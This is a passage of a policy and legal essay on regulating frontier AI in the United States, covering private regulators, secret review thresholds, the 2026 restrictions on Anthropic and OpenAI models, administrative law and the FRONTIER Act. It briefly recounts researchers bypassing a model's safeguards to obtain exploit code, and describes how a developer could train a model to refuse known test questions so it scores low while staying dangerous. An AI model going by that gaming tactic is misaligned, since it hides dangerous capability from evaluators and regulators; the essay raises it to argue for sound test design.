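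Competition could also tempt private regulators to win customers by helping them cheat on the government's goals, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge. They answer that a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, and that rival regulators would expose one another. Their answer is much stronger for banks or self-driving cars than for frontier AI. If three regulators served five developers, the government would have three firms to watch instead of five. A regulator with two equal clients would lose half its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a kind of AI.

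In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen and colleagues propose separating specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation in both structure and funding. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies could fund shared testing infrastructure. Under Rule T, a publicly funded group would choose the test and the pass mark of 60, developers would help pay for the equipment, and independent evaluators would produce the scores. Developers would then not be funding the people who set their pass mark, but they could still influence them, since much of the expertise is in the companies and a specification writer may hope to work for one. Independent funding also doesn't give a group democratic standing. A charitable foundation with no stake in AI might still have no right to decide how much danger the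 public should accept.

Some officials fear that large developers want regulation to keep out competitors. Bessent told a congressional committee that the large labs must not have "regulatory capture", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against new rules that would act as an anti-competitive "moat".

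A government can also capture a regulator. TechCentral reports that after export controls made Anthropic disable two models in June, the R Street Institute warned that such orders could become a tool against any "inconvenient" company. Amodei's agency would depend less on industry than Hassabis's body, but a president who wanted to punish a developer might find it more useful. Fixed terms for its leaders and a right of appeal to a court would reduce that risk.

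### Which regulator?

If California, New York and the federal government each published a sensible version of Rule F with a different form, any of the three would let developers read one another's reports. The need for a common form therefore doesn't settle whose form a developer should use. Philosophers call this the particularity problem, because good reasons to support some institution of a certain kind are not yet reasons to obey a particular one. Simmons's example of Amnesty International raises the same problem.

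On Raz's account, the right to write the rules depends largely on which regulator can coordinate developers. If four of the five developers already use California's form, the fifth does best to use it too. This is sensible for formats, where little besides coordination is at stake, but for thresholds it would give authority to whichever government had moved first or had the largest market. Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbour and governs it well, and he concludes that good government is not enough to give the state the right to rule there. His critics reply that real annexations involve violence and injustice, which may explain the intuition that the state lacks this right. A regulator that writes the first rule on a subject has not conquered anyone, but it still needs some connection to the people it claims to act for.

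Democratic theory suggests matching the regulator to the people affected. A biological attack could kill people in every state, so Congress has a better claim to set Rule T than California does. A strict state threshold also affects people in other states. If New York set the limit at 50 and a developer released the same model nationwide, a hospital in Ohio would wait for the filter because of a decision no Ohioan had a vote in. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, takes roughly this position. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states kept control of matters such as fraud and children's safety online.

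Congress has the better claim to write the rules, but state law still binds developers until it legislates. Congress has set no threshold for them to follow instead, and California's legislature represents many of the people at risk. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for safety legislation in the new Congress but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

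The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A federal minimum works well for thresholds, because a developer that meets the strictest limit meets them all. It works poorly for reporting formats, because a state could call its own longer form more protective, and developers would again have to fill in several forms. Congress could instead fix a single form nationwide and let states exceed the federal minimum on safeguards.

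Regulators have a good claim to set rules for foreign models sold in their countries, where their citizens bear the risk. Hadfield and Clark suggest a way to spare companies from duplicate rules. In their example, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each decide which of seven private regulators of facial recognition to license. A company that chose a regulator licensed in all three countries could enter each market, although each government would still set its own targets.

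This would not work for a developer that publishes its model's weights because, as TechCentral notes, no authority can recall a model once its weights are public. If one country allowed publication at scores up to 80 and every other country stopped at 60, a model that scored 75 could be published in the first country and spread to the rest, so the most permissive government would in effect set the threshold for everyone. The governments would then need a common rule as much as developers do. But Nguyen and colleagues expect American allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and no existing regulator has authority over all the countries involved.

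## Can a threshold bind if it is secret or set case by case?

Governments and developers can argue about who should set the limit in Rule T because they all know it is 60. In the summer of 2026 the US government classified its threshold for which new models to review. It also restricted two companies' models individually, one by a private letter and the other by a request.

### The events of summer 2026

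President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave security agencies 60 days to create a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", and developers could volunteer to give the government access to these for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often describe this period as the month before public release, but the trusted partners may get a model before the public does. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

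Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either version. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

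Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day, which is why accounts of how long this lasted differ by a day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the letter to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. It nevertheless added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

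Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the release to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 companies on 26 June and released the model generally on 9 July. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default".

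The White House finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline and showed it to selected companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. During a review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

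The assessment process and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House has not published it. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document and have had to rely on memory. In a September report by Axios, one person familiar with the definition of a covered model summarised it as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

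The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for its release. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had submitted another model, Astra, and called the review "productive".

### Fuller's requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight different ways. Fuller concluded that laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and that officials should apply them as announced. He thought that real legal systems meet most of these requirements only to some degree, but that a system that failed completely at any one would not be law.

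| Requirement | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Review framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | No, it named two models | No, it concerned one release | Yes, for closed models |
| Public | No | No, though OpenAI disclosed it | No |
| Prospective | Yes, but it came without warning | Yes | Yes |
| Clear | Partly | Partly | No |
| Possible to obey | Only by cutting off every user | Yes | Yes |

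An order to a single company is not objectionable in itself, since judges issue them every day. Fuller objected to deciding every case afresh, without general rules. Commerce can partly answer this objection, because a published statute allows it to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. His letter covered all foreign nationals. Commerce had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Even a developer that had studied the published rules carefully would not have expected the letter, so Commerce also did badly on Fuller's requirement that officials apply rules as announced.

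The letter was prospective in Fuller's sense, since it did not punish Anthropic for having released the models, but its wording was far from clear. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought it so badly drafted that it might not restrict access through a chatbot at all. Anthropic also had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could obey only by doing far more than Lutnick had asked.

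The framework's vagueness is easier to fix, because developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is covered and, if the answer comes promptly, plan around it. But a company that was not invited to the meetings may not know enough about the process to ask.

### Can a secret rule coordinate anyone?

A regulator helps developers coordinate by establishing what they can expect of one another. Suppose A and B each want to hold back dangerous models as long as the other does, and Rule T is in force with a secret limit. B releases a model that scored 65. B has followed the rule if the limit is 70 and broken it if the limit is 60. A cannot tell which, so it learns nothing about whether it can trust B. A also doesn't know whether it may release its own model, which scored 63. Because the secret limit gives A and B no shared expectations, the need to coordinate gives them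 no reason to follow it.

The regulator could still coordinate the developers by announcing its decisions, as a police officer at a junction can direct traffic without telling drivers the plan. Having all five developers wait for one regulator's permission can reduce the danger even if they never learn how it decides. But then they are following its decisions, not its threshold, and they also need to know that their rivals are waiting. Under the 2026 framework, neither the companies nor the government has to reveal who took part in a review or what it found, so a developer that submits its model gets little assurance that anyone else has.

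Unexplained decisions also make it hard to know which of a developer's reasons an order replaces, since for Raz that depends on what the authority was meant to weigh. Anthropic's best argument against the order was its evidence that weaker models could do what Fable had done. Anthropic was not entitled to act on that evidence if Commerce had taken it into account, but if officials were unaware of it, it might have remained a good reason against the order. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no way to tell which was the case. The company obeyed and protested publicly, which is usually the right response for a developer in that position.

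### Questions, pass marks and decisions

Semafor's *View* suggests that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could be useful in cyberattacks and in defending against them. A published cyber benchmark might also show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most, and companies can train a model to do well on a test they have seen. These are good reasons for some secrecy, but how much depends on whether the government is hiding its test questions, its pass mark or its decision to apply the rule.

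Keeping test questions secret is easy to defend. A developer taking Rule T's test wants a low score, so it would cheat by teaching its model to fail. Suppose a model gives useful help with 80% of questions about biological weapons. If the test's 100 questions were public, the developer could train the model to refuse most of them, lowering its score to 10 while the model still answered 80% of the others. A regulator with fresh questions would catch this. A developer can still know what it has to achieve when the questions are secret, just as a learner driver can know the rules of the road without knowing the test route. The standards body that Hassabis proposed would also keep its tests hidden.

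Hiding the pass mark does much less to prevent cheating than hiding the questions. If the questions are secret and every run counts, a developer can reliably score below 60 only by making its model less dangerous, which is the purpose of the rule. The developer might stop at 59, but a regulator that considers 59 too dangerous can publish a lower limit. A secret limit also burdens cautious companies more than reckless ones. If developers know only that the limit is between 50 and 75, a cautious one will hold back any model that scores above 50, while a reckless one will submit a model that scores 74 and hope it passes.

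Sometimes the threshold is sensitive. If the NSA covered any model that could break into a certain kind of power-station controller, publishing this would reveal to attackers that the controller could be broken into. The government could then show the threshold only to developers, and the order allows it to share its assessments with them "as appropriate". Developers that had all seen the same threshold could coordinate on it, but newcomers could not, which is why Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects to a process that mostly large companies have seen. Voters also could not judge whether the threshold was reasonable. A congressional committee could review it in private on their behalf, which would be a poor substitute for publication but better than leaving it to the NSA alone.

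Secrecy is hardest to justify when the government restricts a particular model. Officials might reasonably delay an announcement for a few days if it would reveal an unfixed flaw. After that, secrecy mainly prevents people from checking that the government treats similar models alike. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that some observers suspected the administration of singling the company out. The suspicion may be unfair, but Commerce could have answered it by publishing its reasons.

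The government could announce a threshold without revealing how anyone got past the safeguards. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that rates techniques for getting past safeguards on how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. If the government said it would act above a certain rating, developers would know the threshold in advance.

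### The example of export controls

Export controls show that a government can publish a threshold without revealing how it assesses the danger. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American rules have for decades stated the encryption key length or hardware performance at which controls begin, while the assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy proposes the same for AI. The government would publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and would then run secret tests.

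The comparison is imperfect, because the length of an encryption key is much easier to measure than a model's skill at hacking. A public threshold for AI would have to use a rough measure, so it would cover some harmless models. That would be a serious defect in a ban on releases, but it matters less when the threshold only triggers a review of at most 30 days. De Mooy would also make release the default when the review period ends, unless officials named a legal power to restrict the model further and explained why they were using it. Without such a limit, a developer wrongly caught by the threshold could wait indefinitely.

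Lutnick did use export-control law against Anthropic, but privately. Commerce regularly sends confidential letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China, and public restrictions often follow. Such letters are a sensible way to deal with a new danger while officials write a rule. But in May 2025 the administration had rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the published control list, so there was no public threshold for AI models. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic agreed to conditions specific to the company, which gave other developers little idea of how they would have been treated.

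### When is a voluntary request binding?

The White House could answer many of these objections by pointing out that the framework is voluntary and people do not need to know rules they are free to ignore. OpenAI also called its staggered release of GPT-5.6 voluntary. But according to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Dean Ball, who proposed the certification scheme for AI developers and once advised the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

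A request is binding in effect if a company would comply even when sure the request had no merit, because the person asking can punish it for refusing. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a developer $100 million, and an order like the one Anthropic received would cost it $400 million. If the developer cares only about money, it should accept the delay whenever it thinks refusing carries more than a 25% chance of such an order. It can reach this conclusion without being threatened if it has seen what happened to a competitor.

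The US Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it thought unsuitable for young people and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. The commission had no power to ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited them to ask what they had done about the lists. The court treated this as censorship in practice. The case was about free speech, but it suggests that elsewhere, too, it matters what officials can do to those who refuse and whether they follow up.

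By these measures, OpenAI was under considerable pressure. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 on 24 June with Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier and now wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI said it cooperated because this was "the strongest path to broader availability", which a company might say if it expected refusal to cause a longer delay. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so it might have agreed to a short preview anyway. Better evidence would come from a company that refused a similar request and released its model without suffering for it.

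Having no real choice would not by itself have given OpenAI a duty to comply. Pressure gives a company the same kind of reason to comply that Adams's robber gives his victim, and that reason gets weaker as the threatened harm gets smaller. A government that wants its requests to create duties needs some further claim to authority. Calling the requests voluntary makes that claim harder to establish, and it lets officials get the effect of a command without publishing a rule, giving reasons or asking Congress for the power.

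The White House accord that six companies signed in September is more open. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They know what they have promised, and an outsider can at least ask whether each has hired its auditor. But Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the president's AI task force, also leads the FTC, which has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. A company under investigation might find it hard to refuse the task force's next request, even one that went well beyond the accord.

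## What limits does United States law place on such rules?

Congress has not given any federal agency the power to write Rule F or Rule T, which is partly why officials have relied on requests, promises and one hurried letter. If an agency issued either rule, a developer could sue. A court would ask whether a statute authorises the rule, whether the agency followed the required procedure, whether the agency gave too much power to a private body, and whether the rule violates freedom of speech. With a suitable statute, Rule F should survive fairly easily. Rule T could survive too, but only if Congress had clearly authorised it and the agency could justify the number 60.

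### Power from Congress

The federal government came closest to something like Rule F in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The department would then have asked these companies about their safety tests and the security of their model weights. The department relied on an executive order by President Biden and on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never issued a final rule. Even if it had, a power to collect information could not have supported Rule T.

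A new statute would have to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. Congress may not give away its power to make laws, but it may let an agency fill in the details if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle". A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, calls this test remarkably lax. The Supreme Court has only twice struck down statutes for failing it, both times in 1935.

The comment discusses *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court case about charges that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. The challengers said that Congress had given the commission too much freedom to decide how much to raise. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because the statute set "determinate standards" for running it, according to HWG's *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies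 Non-Delegation Test* (2025).

*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is closer to Rule T. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited ozone in outdoor air to 0.08 parts per million, under a statute that required it to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. A lower court objected that the agency had no principle for stopping at that number. The Supreme Court replied that a statute need not supply a "determinate criterion" for how much of a harm is too much.

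Congress could therefore tell an AI agency to protect the public from biological weapons with an adequate margin of safety, and let the agency choose the figure of 60. It would be better on democratic grounds for Congress to say how many needless delays are as bad as one unsafe release. American law does not require this, so Rule T could be valid even if no elected official had made its most contested judgement.

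Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides matters of vast economic and political significance, as the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that an emergency statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. An agency that based Rule T on an old consumer protection or defence production law would probably lose on either approach, since a power to hold back any leading AI model is plainly a major one. Congress could solve the problem with one explicit sentence in a new statute. Rule F's form is unlikely to count as a major question.

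*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also ended the courts' 40-year practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. If a statute required developers to report "serious incidents", and the agency thought this included near misses, judges would now decide for themselves whether it did. If the statute instead said "serious incidents, as the agency defines them", Congress would have given the choice to the agency, and judges would check only that it had stayed within reasonable limits. The statute's wording would likewise determine whether the agency or judges decide which models are too dangerous to release.

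### Procedure and reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the significant ones and explain its decision. Rule F would need only a modest explanation. If developers objected that engineers rarely understand an incident within seven days, the agency could reply that developers may send a first report and correct it later.

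The agency would have to work harder to defend Rule T. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. Judges do not demand proof that 60 is better than 59, and in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) the Supreme Court said they should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But in 1980 the Court set aside a rule that cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, because the government had not found that workers faced a significant risk at the old limit.

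An agency could defend a limit of 60 well if it had trials showing that models above that score substantially help untrained people. An agency that chose 60 because two companies already used it would be in roughly the same position as the benzene regulators. The rule could also fail because of measurement error. A developer might comment that a model slightly above the limit will sometimes pass by chance. The agency could respond by requiring several runs, but if it ignored the comment, a court might well return the rule to the agency. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution plan because the EPA had probably failed to answer one important objection.

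The regulator knows less than developers do, and this procedure reduces that disadvantage because developers have a reason to share what they know about a bad test, though less reason to mention that a threshold is too lax. Congress has exempted export controls from most of these requirements, which helps explain how the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models by private letter.

An agency can skip the comment period by issuing guidance, which explains its views but does not bind anyone. Courts look at how officials use a document as well as what they call it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court set aside "guidance" on monitoring air pollution because the agency was treating it as binding. If an AI agency recommended a limit of 60 but investigated every developer that exceeded it, a developer could challenge the recommendation on the same ground.

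### Private rule-makers

Congress has even less freedom to give lawmaking power to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme, in which producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

*Consumers' Research* confirmed that the government may use private help on these terms. A private company advises the FCC on how much money its subsidies need, but the Court found "no impermissible transfer of authority" because the FCC keeps the final decision (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*, 2025).

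FINRA's rules depend on the same arrangement. The SEC approves most of them before they take effect, can rewrite any of them and can reverse FINRA's penalties. The power to reject rules may not be enough on its own. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the rule-making power of a private horseracing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not modify the authority's rules. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to modify them. If a body modelled on FINRA wrote Rule T, its public overseer would therefore need the power to change 60 to 65.

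*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) raised doubts about enforcement by private regulators. FINRA had tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure, with the expulsion taking effect before the SEC could review it. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional, because a private body could have put the firm out of business before any public official had considered the case. The court let FINRA continue its hearing and did not question its power to write rules. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

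A private AI body could lawfully run Rule T's test and recommend a delay. It is less clear whether its decision could stop a release immediately. A three-month delay might make a large developer lose a lead that no later appeal could restore, though it would not destroy the developer. Suspending every decision until the government had reviewed it would protect the developer, but a dangerous model could be released in the meantime. The simplest solution is for a public official to approve each delay before it begins, within a few days of the test.

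An agency could also incorporate a private standard by reference, but federal regulations limit the incorporation to the edition the agency names. If the private body later lowered its limit from 60 to 50, developers would have no legal duty to meet the new limit until the agency adopted it.

### Speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. Judges usually examine other compelled speech much more strictly.

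In 2024 a federal appeals court found that requirements in two California laws were probably unconstitutional. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. That law kept the assessments confidential, so a reporting requirement is not necessarily lawful just because the reports go only to the government.

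Rule F should be lawful because it mainly requires facts about what happened and when, such as the theft of a file or the bypassing of a safeguard. A rule requiring developers to publish their opinions of how dangerous their models are would be easier to challenge, although the danger of a biological weapon is much less a matter of political opinion than the meaning of "extremism".

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. This was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, so it is only modest support for disclosure rules.

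Rule T's filter stops a model from answering certain questions, and a developer could argue that the answers are protected speech. The law on this is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Even if it is speech, the government may sometimes restrict it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, though that ban covered only people working with listed groups, while Rule T would block answers to everyone. A filter limited to practical help with weapons still has a good chance of surviving a court challenge, but a threshold for "offensive opinions" would almost certainly fail.

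### The bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, by statute and directed it to develop voluntary standards and test models. The draft would have raised CAISI's annual budget from $15 million to $100 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office.

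The draft's binding duties resembled those in the state laws. It would have required large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks and to hire federally licensed auditors. Every six months, the auditors would have checked whether a developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The draft would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models.

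CAISI's voluntary work could not easily have grown into Rule T. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), in its draft text, would have barred any government from using information a company gave CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity. If a developer had shared a score of 63, CAISI could have advised the developer to wait, but no agency could have used the score to require it.

The sponsors never introduced the draft as a bill. According to Capitol Releases, after seven weeks of consultation they reworked the parts that concerned the Commerce Department into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

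| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Licensed assessors | For all large developers | Only for those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
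| Power to stop a model | None, except court orders to comply with the Act | Emergency orders |
| State laws displaced | Laws on model development, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

The U.S. House of Representatives' new bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would come close to authorising Rule F. It would let the Under Secretary prescribe "formats" for reports after notice and comment, but Congress would set the deadline itself. The agency could therefore choose the order of the fields but could not set a seven-day deadline.

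Rule T would be much harder to defend. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and might argue that a limit of 60 was one of them. But the bill describes the thresholds as those "utilized by such developer", and Trahan's office calls the rule-making power "narrow" in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A court that gave the agency no deference would probably conclude that Congress had let developers choose the number. The bill is even less flexible on training compute. The agency may only raise the 10^26 threshold, so it could not lower it if better methods made smaller models just as dangerous.

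The licensed assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh the risk that remained. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths, or an expected 100 deaths, but doctors using it would save 150 lives. Its risk might be acceptable under the bill, but Rule T would block its release without safeguards if it scored 63. An assessor could recommend changes, and the developer would have to respond within 14 days but would not have to adopt them. The assessors would therefore have less power than FINRA, and *Alpine* poses little threat to them.

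The bill would control releases mainly through emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. Unlike Rule T, these orders would apply to one developer at a time, and no test score would trigger them automatically. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground in any other way. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be unenforceable if officials had sent it on this ground without following the bill's procedure.

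*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The current Congress ends in early January, so she will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 senators will be four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and the president could veto the bill.

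### The fight over state law

Congress has twice declined to block state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt through that year's defence bill also failed. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

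An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Federal law overrides state law only if it comes from the Constitution, a treaty, a statute or a rule that a statute authorises. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement declaring that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group has the better argument, because a policy statement is guidance, and after *Loper Bright* judges would not have to accept the commission's view of what federal law displaces.

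The Justice Department could instead argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that difficult, because the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

Political pressure has limited state AI laws more than these legal theories have. In May, Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. In February, the White House told a Utah legislative leader that a proposed safety law was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

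A statute could do what the order cannot, but drafting one is difficult. The June draft distinguished between developing a model and using it, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state laws do not. A law about what chatbots may tell children, for example, might require a company to retrain its model. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by naming three subjects, but it bars only "new" obligations without saying what they must be newer than. California could argue that SB 53 survives because it is already in force, although Trahan's summary names it as one of the laws the clause was aimed at.

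Her November revision would leave stricter state laws in place. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 48 hours. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wants one national approach and says that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. That concern is reasonable for AI laws in general, but it is a weak objection to frontier rules, because their main duties fall only on very large companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts.

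### Does a valid rule exclude a developer's own reasons?

Suppose Congress did authorise Rule T, the agency adopted it properly, and a developer released a model that had scored 63. American law would mostly treat the rule as exclusionary. The rule applies only to models that score above 60, so the developer could argue in court that its engineers had tested the wrong model, but it could not argue that the model it released was harmless.

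Sincere disagreement with a rule would not excuse breaking it either. *Cheek v. United States* (1991) concerned an airline pilot who had stopped filing income tax returns. The Supreme Court held that his belief that the tax law was unconstitutional was no defense to the charge that he had broken it "willfully", although an honest misunderstanding of the law could be.

Ehrenberg used the defence of necessity as evidence that law does not claim to pre-empt people's own reasons. Federal law gives him limited support. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to let a group that supplied marijuana to patients plead medical necessity, because Congress had decided that the drug had no accepted medical use. The Court said the defence cannot succeed where the legislature has made a "determination of values". This is close to Raz's view that a directive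 excludes the reasons its author was meant to consider. The developer therefore could not ask a court to create an exception for epidemics if Congress had rejected one. The defence might be available if Congress had never considered epidemics, though the Court called it an open question whether federal judges may recognise a necessity defence that no statute provides.

A developer accused of breaking a rule can sometimes argue in its defence that the rule is invalid. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that courts hearing enforcement cases may decide whether an agency has read a statute correctly, unless Congress has said otherwise. Congress did so during the Second World War, when it gave merchants 60 days to protest against a price limit through a special procedure. Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer, did not use the procedure, and in 1944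 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for overcharging without letting him argue that the limit was unlawful. Under a similar clause in the FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge a final emergency order in a Washington court, but could not raise that challenge as a defence after breaking the order.

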